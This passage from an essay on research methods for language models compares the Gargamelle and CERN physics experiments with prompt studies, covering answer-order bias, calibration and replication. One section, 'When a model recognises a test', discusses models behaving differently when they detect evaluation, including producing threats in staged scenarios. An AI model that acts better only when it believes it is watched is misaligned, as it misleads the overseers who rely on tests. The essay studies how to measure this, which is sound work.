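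He might instead keep trying until the output appears and report how many attempts he needed. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.999, so if the output first appears on the 20th attempt, the ratio is about 19. The ratio falls to 1 at about the 79th attempt, and a first appearance after that is evidence against the phenomenon.

Her colleague may also have decided what was striking only after reading the output. Suppose 200 different things would have impressed him, and each appears by chance in 0.1 per cent of runs, independently of the others. A single run then has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one. Even though he made only one attempt, the fair comparison is with the probability of getting any output he would have reported.

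The Gargamelle group made 360,000 attempts, if each antineutrino picture counts as one. This did not undermine its result, because the expected background of 0.03 covered the whole film and the group had fixed the kind of event it wanted in advance. Its figures also allow a likelihood ratio, which Hasert and colleagues did not report. The theory of Weinberg and Salam predicted between 0.4 and 8.0 events in the antineutrino film, depending on the Weinberg parameter, which was then unknown. For independent events with an expected number m, the probability of exactly one is m × e^(−m). At the low end of the prediction m is 0.43, including the background, and the ratio is

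(0.43 × e^(−0.43)) / (0.03 × e^(−0.03)) ≈ 10

If the true background was anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05, the ratio was between about 27 and 6. At the high end of the predictions for neutral currents, 8 events, finding only one would have favoured background alone by about 11 to 1. So the electron supported neutral currents only if they were rare. To judge the evidence, physicists needed to know how often the phenomenon should produce such an event as well as how often its rivals would.

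### Examples from an early GPT-4

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a study of an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They argued that the model could count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person.

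*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes the study as exploratory. The study used many kinds of prompt and reported new abilities, such as writing stories with messages hidden in their first letters and programming a small 3D game from scratch. These examples are good evidence that this checkpoint could do such things. A single working game is informative because it needs many lines of code that fit together, which would not be expected from random text.

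The examples alone do not establish how often a model produces such outputs. A finished game looks the same whether it came from the first prompt or the fortieth. It is also not always clear how much the user contributed. In Prompt Engineering Guide's *Draw a Person Using Alphabet Letters*, the user asks for a picture and then sends corrections and additions over several rounds. Those corrections are part of the detection procedure, so we can't tell from a good final picture what the model would have drawn unaided.

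The claim about general intelligence was the most ambitious and the least secure. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, argued in Communications of the ACM that nobody could seriously test it, because outsiders had no access to the training data. The likelihood ratio requires the probability of the output without general intelligence, which is unknown. If the training text contained many similar games, the model might produce one by adapting them. The Gargamelle physicists could estimate the contribution of their main rival cause by counting muon events, but outsiders had no comparable way to estimate how likely such adaptation was.

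Marcus also complained that the claim was too open to interpretation, and asked whether a calculator might count as an early and incomplete AGI too. This vagueness affects the top of the ratio, which is the probability of the examples if the claim was true. No one can say what that probability is unless "a form of general intelligence" implies something about which tasks a system will manage and how often.

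His conclusion about testing goes somewhat too far. Researchers can invent tasks that are unlikely to be in any training text, or change a familiar task and see whether the model still succeeds, as "Embers of Autoregression" did when it found GPT-4 better at decoding a simple cipher than at encoding it. He had a partial answer, which he credits to Ernie Davis: OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data, so a new test might not stay new for long. The tested checkpoint was also hard to access. According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human like reasoning abilities*, Microsoft acknowledged that the public version did not perform as well as the one in the study, so an outsider whose prompt failed could not tell whether the original success had been lucky or the model had changed.

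Some later projects have collected series of attempts. For *GPT Unicorn*, the programmer adamkdean, inspired by the Microsoft study, had GPT-4 draw a new unicorn every day to track changes in the model. A long series can show how much the drawings vary. But with only one picture a day, a worse drawing could be due to a change in the model or to chance, so a trend would have to last for many days to be good evidence that the model had changed.

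*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation* (2025) used an explicit stopping rule. Its author gave ChatGPT a description of an unusual picture, such as a rabbit with four ears, and allowed three tries, describing the mistake after each failure. In November 2024, all three tries failed for 11 descriptions, and in July 2025 only four of those still failed. Because the rule is explicit, readers know that a success means "within three tries, with feedback". Some of the improvement may be luck, since even an unchanged system might pass a few tests on a second occasion that it had failed on the first.

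### Exploring before testing

Holtzman and Tan defend exploratory prompting because researchers who had to specify every effect before looking for it would miss those that nobody expected. They argue that developers discovered most of the abilities of language models, often by trying new prompts, rather than designing them. Formal tests mostly choose among existing hypotheses, while exploration can find behaviour that seemed unlikely but turns out to be predictable.

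Their best example is the phrase "let's think step by step". In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that models solved more mathematical problems when the prompt included worked examples of reasoning. Kojima and colleagues then showed that adding this short phrase could produce a similar benefit without the examples. People could try it without understanding the model's internal computation. The discovery also gave other people a claim to test, that the phrase raises accuracy on mathematical problems.

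Holtzman and Tan distinguish this work from prompt engineering, in which people search for the prompt that performs best on a task without trying to learn why. They also distinguish exploratory prompting from what they call prompting studies, which vary prompts in a structured way to confirm a hypothesis. By their distinction, "Sparks" is exploratory prompting and "Embers" is a prompting study.

Their defence has a selection problem of its own. They support it with a list of breakthroughs that began with prompting, but the list omits the surprising outputs that came to nothing, so we can't tell from it how often exploration leads to a real effect. They may not need to show this, because trying a prompt takes very little effort, and exploration can be worthwhile even if most of its discoveries fail, provided that researchers don't present them as established.

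Holtzman and Tan are less convincing when they answer the objection that researchers can search through prompts until a score looks good. They reply that a language model does nothing without a prompt, so a better result with a better prompt is a real capability of the two together. That is a fair defence of a claim about what the system can do, but the measured score can still be too high. Suppose a researcher tries 50 prompts on 100 questions each, and with any of them the model would answer 60 per cent of questions correctly in the long run. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 50 will typically be about 71 per cent. On new questions, the model would score around 60 per cent with that same prompt.

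New data solve the same problem for a striking output. In the invented example, a hit somewhere in 1,000 attempts gave a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, but the researcher can use it to choose which prompt to examine. She fixes the prompt, the settings and the scoring rule, then runs the prompt 100 more times. If the output's rate is 5 per cent, she should see about five hits, and if it is 0.1 per cent, she will probably see none. Three hits would give a likelihood ratio of about 950 in favour of the higher rate, and no hits would give a ratio of about 150 in favour of the lower one. She must exclude the original hit from this count because it was her reason for choosing the prompt.

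## How can an artifact be ruled out without a theory of the model?

A striking output may recur in new runs because of an artifact. A model that always picks the first answer on a list will do so in every run, and a researcher who never reorders the list may mistake this habit for an opinion. She can test for this by reordering the list, even though nobody yet fully understands how the model turns a prompt into a reply.

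Bogen and Woodward discuss the same objection in physics, that physicists can trust bubble chamber photographs as evidence for particles only if they can trace in detail how the photographs came about. Bogen and Woodward think this is false. Scientists judge the reliability of data mainly by repeating experiments, controlling for confounders, testing their instruments and using statistics, and they can do most of this without explaining the data.

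People could test for artifacts in optical microscope images even while they misunderstood how the microscope forms them. Until Ernst Abbe's work in 1873, they generally didn't know that diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes small structures, plays an important part. But they could check whether the same objects showed up by a different physical process, or whether moving a specimen changed the image as expected. If they suspected that a stain had created some feature, they could try another stain or none.

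Bogen and Woodward add that theories of basic mechanisms have often changed dramatically, while the evidence for most phenomena has survived. If people could rely on data only when they had the right theory of how the data arose, each change would have cast doubt on many old results. This is encouraging for research on language models, because today's theories of their internal computation may not last long.

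Critics of an experiment don't need an explanation either. Parapsychologists claim to have evidence of telepathy, and their critics reply that the experiments did not exclude fraud, unconscious cues or chance. The sociologist Trevor Pinch objected that the critics offered only a collection of unrelated explanations, often without evidence for any of them. Bogen and Woodward answer that the critics need only show that the experiments left these possibilities open. That standard would be too easy to meet if every imaginable flaw counted, so a fair critic should name causes known to produce similar results, such as the order of answer options in experiments on language models.

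### How many of the showers came from neutrons?

In the CERN experiment, stray neutrons were a confounder because they could produce showers without a muon. The physicists could not derive the number of these neutrons from basic principles. It depended on features of the beam and equipment that they could not measure directly, and on the strong force, which binds atomic nuclei and for which they had no adequate theory.

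They estimated the number in several ways instead. Some wrote computer simulations that followed neutrons through random collisions, and others used a thermodynamic argument that treated the neutrons as in equilibrium with the neutrino beam. Bogen and Woodward say that each method was doubtful on its own, but that the results agreed well enough to set an upper limit on the neutron background.

The positions of the showers also helped distinguish neutrons from neutrinos. A neutron travels on average about 80 centimetres through the liquid before it interacts, so only about 8 per cent of neutrons would get through two metres (e^(−200/80)). Neutrinos hardly ever interact, so they should produce showers evenly throughout the chamber. The candidates were spread fairly evenly, and Bogen and Woodward count this in favour of neutral currents.

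Haidt, a member of the group, recalls that the argument from position was weaker than it looked. At a meeting in March 1973, the group had 102 candidates in the neutrino film, against 428 comparable charged-current events, and many members were euphoric. But the beam was much wider than the part of the chamber they were using, so neutrinos also struck the heavy material along the chamber's sides. Neutrons from that material could enter anywhere along the chamber's length, which would also produce an even spread of events. A fast neutron could also set off a cascade of collisions in the shielding, which would reach further than a single neutron.

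The group therefore needed to estimate how many of the 102 candidates were neutron showers. Some neutrons came from neutrino collisions inside the chamber, and the photograph then showed both the collision and the neutron's later shower. The neutrino film contained 15 such pairs. The physicists calculated how many neutron showers without a visible origin they should expect for each pair. If all 102 candidates were neutrons, the observed ratio would be 102/15, or 6.8, whereas the calculation for that case gave 1 ± 0.3. With more realistic assumptions about the neutrons, it gave 0.7 ± 0.3, which implies about 10 neutron showers among the candidates. Even if this estimate was too low by a factor of three, about 70 candidates would remain.

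Bogen and Woodward point out that this result concerns the total and does not settle whether a particular photograph, such as the 38th, shows a neutron. But the case supports their thesis a little less clearly than they suggest. Haidt describes a calculation that followed protons and neutrons through successive collisions, using published measurements of how such particles lose energy. This calculation was a causal model of the confounder, so the physicists had to know a good deal about neutrons, even though they could not explain individual photographs.

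Keeping a confounder out is often safer than calculating its effect. Bogen and Woodward's example is an experiment that detected neutrinos from the sun in a vat of cleaning fluid. Cosmic rays can produce the same traces in the fluid, so the physicists put the vat a mile underground. At the surface, cosmic rays would have produced too many traces to correct for reliably, even with a good theory of their effect.

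Artifacts are easier to rule out in prompt experiments because the researcher writes the prompt. She can't remove some suspected confounders, such as the order of options in a list, but she can randomize them so that they favour no answer on average.

### Surveys and the letter A

Suppose a model picks the first of two options 80 per cent of the time, whatever the options are. If "agree" always comes first, the researcher records 80 per cent agreement. If she randomises the order, "agree" comes first in half the runs, and she records

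0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

or 50 per cent. The apparent opinion disappears, and she doesn't have to know why the model prefers the first option.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, applied this remedy to a popular method. Researchers had been giving models questions from public surveys and comparing their answers with those of different groups of people, to find out whose opinions the models reflect. They labelled the answer options A, B and so on, took the model's probability of producing each letter next, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1.

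Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. The questions covered sex, education, health insurance, income and other topics. A model has no health insurance, so its answers are interesting only as possible signs of which people its training text represents. The researchers had answers from about 3.2 million Americans for comparison.

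They first kept the survey's own order and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options. Their measure was normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log k

where p_i is the probability of option i and k the number of options. H is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. For two options at 80 and 20 per cent, it is 0.72. Among Americans, H varies greatly from question to question. The population is split almost evenly by sex, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The models' entropy hardly depended on the question and rose steadily with the size of the model.

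Someone might have taken this for a discovery about scale, for example that larger models represent more diverse populations. To test for a simpler cause, the researchers moved the answers around while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They then measured

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. A model that responded only to the content of the answers would score zero. The model in the invented example would score 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose A nearly every time. Models trained to follow instructions had about as much of it as the others. The bias also persisted when the option labelled A was not first on the list, so the letter had an effect of its own.

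The researchers then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, or over a sample when there were too many. They sampled up to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, but only up to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. After this adjustment, the base models, which had no instruction training, gave nearly even answers to every question, and the trend with size disappeared. The entropy of the instruction-trained models' answers varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to the human ones, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

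These results suggest another explanation for some earlier findings. If a model's answers are close to 50–50, a group that splits 55–45 will look more like the model than a group that splits 80–20, whatever the questions are about. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and poorly matched widowed people and those over 65. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that, in the same surveys, the well-matched groups gave some of the most even answers and the poorly matched ones some of the least even. They found a similar pattern in international surveys with about 2,300 questions. The ranking of groups therefore reflects differences among the groups more than properties of the models.

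The researchers suggest that small models favour A because they haven't yet learned to handle multiple-choice questions. Even if this explanation is wrong, that would not affect the main result, which depends only on what happened when the order changed.

Randomising the order of the options can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model prefers "agree" to "disagree" by odds of 2 to 1, and that being first multiplies an option's odds by 4. The odds of "agree" are then 8 to 1 (89 per cent) when it comes first and 2 to 4 (33 per cent) when it comes second. The average is 61 per cent, below the 67 per cent that odds of 2 to 1 would give. If being first multiplies the odds by 99, the average falls to 50.7 per cent, and the preference is almost undetectable. A nearly even result after randomising can therefore mean either that the model has no preference or that the order effect was large enough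 to hide one. This probably matters most for the small models, which had the strongest A-bias.

If the order effect multiplies the odds, the researcher can undo it by multiplying the odds from the two orders and taking the square root. In the first case this gives √(8 × 0.5) = 2, the true preference. But this correction requires an assumption about how order and content combine inside the model, which simple randomising does not. Publishing the results for each order lets readers see how large the order effect is.

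Fixing the order problem also leaves other local factors in place. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which models' multiple-choice answers did not always match the answers they wrote in their own words. Adjusting a survey result rules out one artifact, but a claim about the model's opinions needs further checks.

These figures may not hold for newer models. Even within the study, instruction training seemed to bring answers closer to the census only in the largest models. Later researchers have continued to vary answer order, and *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes reversed options among the conditions it tests on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Since A-bias differed so much among the 43 models, a researcher with a new model should measure it again, which for two-option questions means running each one twice, once in each order.

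### Flashes from a covered source

Randomising works only for confounders that somebody has thought of, but another kind of test can expose a faulty procedure before anyone knows what is wrong with it.

In the 1920s, Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge and Hans Pettersson's group in Vienna disagreed about whether elements such as carbon emit protons when alpha particles (helium nuclei) strike them. In both groups, observers looked through a microscope at a screen and counted the tiny flashes it gave off when charged particles hit it. They also had to distinguish the flashes of protons from those of alpha particles, which differed in brightness.

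Bogen and Woodward, following the historian Roger Stuewer, recount that the Cambridge group settled the matter largely by testing the observers. Even trained people could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of flash. The Vienna observers also kept reporting proton flashes when the supposed source was fully shielded. If protons from the source had caused their reports, the reports should have stopped.

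This showed that the Vienna counts were not good evidence that carbon emits protons, although it did not prove that carbon emits none. The Cambridge physicists could discredit the counts without a theory of human vision or an explanation of the mistaken reports.

A researcher can do the same with prompts by running a condition in which the effect should disappear. In the switching experiment, the control could replace the objection with a neutral message such as "Could you say that again?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model switches in 55 per cent of runs after an objection and in 40 per cent after a neutral message. The objection then accounts for only 15 of the 55 points that the researcher would have attributed to it without the control. The other 40 appear whenever the user asks for a second answer.

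The shield in the flash experiment blocked the particles without changing the rest of the apparatus. When she removes an objection from a conversation, she also changes other things, because the message that replaces it has its own length, tone and meaning. For example, "Could you say that again?" may suggest that something was wrong. She therefore needs a sample of neutral messages, for the same reason she needed a sample of objections.

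A procedure can also pass this test because it is insensitive. An observer who never reported a flash would have made no errors with the source covered. To find out whether a procedure can detect an effect, researchers have to try it where they know the effect is present.

### Calibration on a known effect

Calibration means testing a procedure on something whose properties are already known. Bogen and Woodward take the idea from the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin, who pointed out that an apparatus gains credibility when it reproduces familiar phenomena. They think calibration is more useful than trying to calculate every possible disturbance when the equipment is complicated and may fail in ways nobody predicted.

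The CERN group's neutron calculation underwent such a test only after publication. In the autumn of 1973, some prominent physicists suspected that the group had underestimated the cascades, and rumours spread that the American experiment had lost the effect. Haidt recounts that CERN's management then decided to check the calculation directly. In November and December, the laboratory fired single protons into Gargamelle at four known energies, from 4 to 19 billion electronvolts. Protons start the same kind of cascade as neutrons, but the experimenters could choose the protons' energy and see them arrive.

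The group fixed the critical questions beforehand and predicted the answers with its existing program, changing only the starting particle. The main questions were how far a proton would travel before its first visible interaction and how far the whole cascade would reach. The measurements agreed well with the predictions. This was a more demanding test than checking whether the program could reproduce the neutrino data, because the doubts were about its treatment of cascades, which the proton experiment tested directly.

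For a language model, the equivalent is a checkpoint trained to have a known trait. A colleague could train two copies of one checkpoint, one to abandon correct answers whenever users object and one to keep them. The researcher then tests both without knowing which is which.

Suppose her procedure gives a switching rate of 92 per cent for the copy that always switches and 12 per cent for the copy that never does. If it makes the same errors on other models, a model with a true rate t will have a measured rate of

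r = 0.92t + 0.12(1 − t)

so t = (r − 0.12)/0.80. A measured rate of 52 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 50 per cent, and a measured rate of 12 per cent is no evidence of switching at all. She can work this out without discovering what causes the errors. The same approach would help with surveys. A model trained to prefer "agree" by 2 to 1 would show how much of a real preference remains visible after randomising the order.

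Calibration assumes that training produced the intended trait and that a deliberately trained trait shows up in the same way as one that arose by accident. Training doesn't always succeed, so researchers have to confirm the trait by another method, such as reading replies to a separate set of objections. A deliberately trained trait might also be cruder and easier to detect than an accidental one. The CERN group had good reason to use protons in place of neutrons, because physicists knew that both behave alike in a cascade. Researchers who study models have less evidence that the two kinds of trait are alike, but they can train the trait at several strengths and by different methods, and check whether the measured rate follows the true rate each time.

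*Data, Phenomena, and Reliability* (Woodward 2000) gives a general account of what such tests are for. Woodward argues that the link between data and a phenomenon is empirical rather than a logical relation between statements. It depends on whether the data, and the conclusions investigators draw from them, have the right pattern of counterfactual dependence on the phenomenon, meaning how they would have differed if the phenomenon had been different. In the simplest case, the researcher would have reached a different conclusion if the phenomenon had been absent.

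The Vienna observers failed this condition, since they reported protons with or without a source. A survey that lists its answer options in a fixed order fails it for a model that always picks A, because the recorded answers would be the same whatever the model's preferences were. Nobody can detect this failure by studying one log more closely, because the log contains only what happened, and reliability also depends on what the procedure would have produced if the model had been different.

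Feest (2024), in *What is the Replication Crisis a Crisis Of?*, uses Woodward's definition to separate reliability from replicability, which is the ability to get the same data again. Psychologists often use "reliability" to mean replicability, as in the test-retest reliability that Lin discusses. Feest thinks that reliable data presumably have to be replicable, but that replicability is not enough. The experimenter's intervention must also have triggered the effect of interest, and the data must measure that effect. In the switching experiment, the message has to work as an objection, and the score has to pick out replies that abandon the right answer. In a study of opinions, a preference for the letter A is highly replicable but meets neither condition.

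### When a model recognises a test

People often behave differently when they know they are being studied. Holtzman and Tan state that language models "do not suffer from observer effects", and list this among the reasons why models are easier to study than people. They add that a researcher can make a model almost deterministic and run many experiments on it in parallel.

They are right about one kind of observer effect. Running a prompt doesn't change a checkpoint's weights, and a fresh conversation contains no trace of earlier ones, so a model doesn't become tired or practised between runs. But people also react to signs that they are being watched, and a prompt can contain such signs. It may mention an invented company, present an unusually neat moral dilemma, or resemble published test questions in the training text. If the model responds differently to prompts with these features, whether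 or not it is conscious of anything, its behaviour in tests will be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

Feest describes a case from psychology in which being observed mattered. In 1988 Strack and colleagues had people hold a pen in their mouths in a way that imitated a smile, and these people seemed to find cartoons funnier. A later replication found no such effect. According to Feest, researchers traced the difference to a small change: the replicators had filmed their participants, which introduced a confounder even though they were trying to repeat the experiment carefully. Feest concludes that sensitivity to context is part of what psychologists study and not just a nuisance to remove. The same could be true of a model that behaves better in tests, since its developer would want to know about that tendency for its own sake.

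Whether a model can distinguish tests from real use is a separate question from whether recognising a test changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. Researchers can check the first by asking the model to sort a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. If it does better than chance, it can recognise tests, at least when asked. But accurate sorting provides no evidence that recognition changes behaviour, because a model might sort 90 per cent of transcripts correctly and still behave the same way in both settings, just as a person can notice a camera and ignore it.

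Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a researcher could look there for the effect of recognizing a test. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 1 per cent of the runs in which it writes that the situation may be a test, and in 6 per cent of the others. Recognition may have made it more cautious, but crude and implausible scenarios could also cause both the remark and the good behaviour, for instance if their harmful option is obviously a bad idea. The two rates come from different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't separate these explanations.

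A better design keeps the scenario and changes only the signs that it is a test. The researcher might replace an invented company name with a plausible one and add the untidy details of real correspondence, while keeping the task and the opportunity for harm the same. If harmful behaviour rises from 2 to 6 per cent, the signs probably affected the model's behaviour. She also needs a control with equally large edits unrelated to testing, in case any change of wording has this effect. Adding "this is a test" is less informative, because the model may treat it as an instruction to be careful.

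Holtzman and Tan dismiss the observer effect, but their other points help show that it is easier to measure in models than in people. A researcher can run the same checkpoint through the same situation as often as she likes, with no trace of the earlier runs, which a psychologist can't do with a person.

Even without such an experiment, she can work out how much recognition could matter, as the CERN group did for neutrons. Let o be the rate of harmful behaviour in her tests and r the share of tests that the model recognises. In the worst case, it never behaves harmfully in a test it recognises, so all the harmful runs come from the remaining share, 1 − r. If the recognised and unrecognised scenarios are otherwise alike, the rate without recognition is then

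o / (1 − r)

If o is 2 per cent, this is 4 per cent when the model recognises half the tests, 10 per cent when it recognises 80 per cent, and 40 per cent when it recognises 95 per cent. A low rate of harm is therefore reassuring only if the model recognises fairly few of the tests.

She therefore needs an upper limit on r. Counting the runs in which the model mentions a test gives only a lower limit, because the model may respond to the signs without mentioning them. Asking the model directly could introduce the idea of a test. Several imperfect estimates that agree would be better than any one of them.

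Recognising a test can also make harmful behaviour more likely. A model may produce a threat in an obviously staged scenario because it continues the text as fiction, and it might never do so with a real email. All the harmful runs could then come from recognised tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be zero. If the experimenter doesn't know which way the effect goes, a measured rate of 2 per cent with 80 per cent recognition is compatible with a rate in ordinary use anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent.

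## Must an effect recur in other hands and other models?

A researcher can check for every artifact she knows of and still be wrong, because she wrote all the prompts, ran them on one checkpoint and scored the replies herself. Other people can repeat her work. With a language model, though, "repeating the experiment" can mean several things, and each of them tests a different claim. In the switching experiment, where a user objects to a correct answer, a second team has at least these options:

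| What the second team does | What changes | Claim that this tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same prompt on the same checkpoint | Only the people, their equipment and the random draws | This checkpoint usually switches after this exact prompt. |
| Writes new objections and questions for the same checkpoint | The items | This checkpoint tends to switch when users object. |
| Repeats the study on a later version | The checkpoint, within one family | Models of this family tend to switch when users object. |
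| Repeats the study on another developer's model | The design and much of the training | Language models tend to switch when users object. |

A failure in one row doesn't refute the claims in the rows above it. If the spring version of a model switches and the autumn version doesn't, the claim about the spring version still stands. A success can also support a narrower claim than it seems to. If ten developers' models all switch after "I don't think that's right", the researchers still don't know whether those models would switch after other objections.

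Teams that try to replicate an effect often change several things at once. A success is then impressive, because the effect survived every change, but a failure is hard to interpret. A team that doesn't find the effect with new questions, a new model and a new scoring rule can't tell which change mattered without going back to the original materials and changing one thing at a time.

The usual terms for repeating an experiment have conflicting definitions. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, follow Roger Peng, who uses "replication" for collecting and analysing new data and "reproducibility" for analysing the original data again. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) uses "reproducibility" when a different team gets the same result with the original authors' materials, and "replicability" when the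 team gets it with materials it built itself. A second team that runs the first team's code and collects new replies is therefore replicating by Peng's definition but reproducing by the ACM's.

Even rerunning the same prompts is difficult. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 articles from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. When the researchers tried to use these materials, only five of the 18 sets were complete enough to run. They could not fully reproduce any of the five studies, although two seemed partly reproducible.

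The failure to run 13 of the studies is not evidence for or against their effects. The five that ran are more informative, but full reproduction is a demanding standard. Angermeir and colleagues ran each experiment several times and counted a published figure as reproduced if it fell within a 95 per cent interval around the new results. If a study reports 20 independent figures, at least one will fall outside its interval 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^20), even when nothing about the model has changed. The three studies that did not seem reproducible at all are more worrying than a failure to reproduce every figure.

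### Five prompting techniques, tested again

Vaugrante and colleagues took five prompting techniques that earlier papers had reported as changing how well models reason, and tested them on new tasks and mostly newer models. They picked 150 tasks by hand from each of five collections, which cover common sense, arithmetic, science, multi-step questions and trick questions. They did this because many published tasks contain mistakes. In one popular collection, almost 11 per cent of the questions had punctuation errors that a simple program could find.

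In June 2024, they gave all 750 tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, at temperature zero. Each model had to write its final answer after a marker. The team scored the answers with text-matching rules, used GPT-4o where the rules failed, and double-checked the scores by hand.

| Technique | What it adds to the task | Original claim | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
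| Step-by-step prompting | "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy rises by 36 per cent on average | No average change |
| ExpertPrompting | A description of an expert for the model to play | Better answers in 48.5 per cent of comparisons | Up 1 point, not significant |
| Sandbagging | A biography of a very educated or very uneducated user | Worse answers for the uneducated user | Down 1 point with either biography, not significant |
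| EmotionPrompting | A phrase such as "This is very important to my career" | A relative improvement of 115 per cent | Up 1 point, not significant |
| Re-Reading | The same task a second time | Accuracy rises by 2.5 to 2.9 points | A significant gain in the two Llama 3 models only |

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. Nearly everything failed by that standard, but the five failures don't all mean the same thing.

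EmotionPrompting seems never to have had much support. The original study tried 11 emotional phrases and emphasised the results of the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the study's own published figures over all the phrases, the relative improvement shrank to 4.4 per cent on one set of tasks and 2.6 per cent overall. Relative figures also make small gains look large. A rise from 2 per cent of answers correct to 4.3 per cent is a relative improvement of 115 per cent, but a gain of 2.3 percentage points.

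Step-by-step prompting is a different case, because the original gains were large and covered 17 models. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that the models changed. Newer models often reason in steps without being told to, so the instruction adds little. Including it lengthened GPT-4o's answers from an average of 531 characters to 931, but barely changed their accuracy. GPT-3.5 gained more than GPT-4o, as this explanation would predict, although neither gain was significant. The original result may well have been right about the models of 2022, but the retest counts against extending it to later ones.

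The phrase seemed to do harm in one comparison, where Llama 3-70B lost 11 points on the multi-step questions. But six models and five task collections made 30 comparisons for this technique alone, and one or two of them would cross the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

The retests of ExpertPrompting and sandbagging measured something different from the originals. The ExpertPrompting study had a language model judge which of two answers was better overall, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues counted correct answers. The sandbagging study used questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A model might repeat a popular myth to an uneducated user and still solve that user's arithmetic problems correctly. The new result therefore limits the original claim to certain kinds of question but doesn't show that it was false.

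Re-Reading shows how little a non-significant result can mean. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of the 750 tasks right. If the analysis treats the answers with and without the technique as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/750) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 points, and a gain has to reach about 4 points to be significant. If the true gain were 2.7 points, as the original study reported for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, a test of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The missing gain in GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence against the original claim. The gains in the two Llama 3 models, on the other hand, were much too large to be plausible accidents.

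Vaugrante and colleagues set out to show that the original claims were "either wrong or not generalizable", and their evidence better supports the conclusion that the claims don't generalize than that they were wrong. They changed the tasks, most of the models and some of the wording together, so they could seldom tell which change had removed an effect. Their results are still useful to anyone who wants to apply a technique to a new model, because that person will be changing all of these things too.

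### Politeness, tips and single questions

An average effect of zero can hide real effects. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that being polite to a model sometimes improves its performance and sometimes lowers it, and that it is hard to predict which will happen on a particular question.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 40 per cent of runs and another in 70 per cent. Adding "please" raises the first rate to 70 per cent and lowers the second to 40 per cent. With 100 runs per question and condition, a change of 30 points is more than four times its standard error, so both changes are almost certainly real. Yet the average rate across the two questions is 55 per cent with or without "please". The phrase helps with the first question, but it would be false to conclude that politeness helps in general.

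A researcher who tests 200 questions at the 5 per cent level should expect about ten to show a difference even if politeness has no effect on the replies. She has to rerun the questions that showed a difference and keep only those where it reappears.

Offers of money have a similar history. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) traces the idea to a social media post suggesting that models respond better when promised a tip. Its experiments added sentences to prompts, ranging from a refusal to tip to an offer of $1,000, and tested them on GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. In 2025, Meincke and Mollick's group tested tips and threats on newer models and reported differences on individual questions that mostly disappeared when averaged.

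Those differences are stable in that the same question and phrase will produce them again. But if nobody can predict which questions the phrase will help and which it will hurt, the phrase acts as a local factor, much like the gap between the lead and the thermometer. If there were a pattern, such as threats regularly helping with arithmetic and harming answers about history, researchers would have found something that could hold for questions they hadn't tried.

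### What a critic has to explain

Someone who sells a course on emotional prompting might reply that he has hundreds of logs in which it worked, and that his critics can't explain any of them. Defenders of parapsychology made the same complaint about critics of telepathy experiments. Bogen and Woodward concede that the complaint would be reasonable if the purpose of science were to explain data.

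They answer that only phenomena call for systematic explanation. Until well-designed and repeatable experiments have established telepathy, there is nothing for a theory to explain, and the critic can admit to having no idea how particular results came about. They add that one can show that a result doesn't replicate without explaining why. In parapsychology, researchers could not reliably repeat their results under rigorous controls, and the signal got weaker as the measurements became more sensitive.

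EmotionPrompting fits this description fairly well. The headline improvement was 115 per cent, but the average over all phrases in the same data was a few per cent, and a new test with more tasks found a gain of about one point. A critic can rest the case on these results without explaining why a particular plea coincided with a correct answer in a particular run in 2023.

If he goes further and says that the original result came from picking the best of 11 phrases, he is making a causal claim and needs evidence for it, such as the recalculated average. He should also be careful with effects that were once strong. At NAL, the neutral currents seemed to disappear after the physicists had "improved" their detector, and finding out why was worth months of work. Step-by-step prompting is similar. If a gain that was large in 17 older models is absent from newer ones, the disappearance may itself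 be a stable pattern that depends on how developers train their models. It would be reasonable to expect a theory to explain such a pattern, but not a scatter of unrelated failures.

### Training on insecure code

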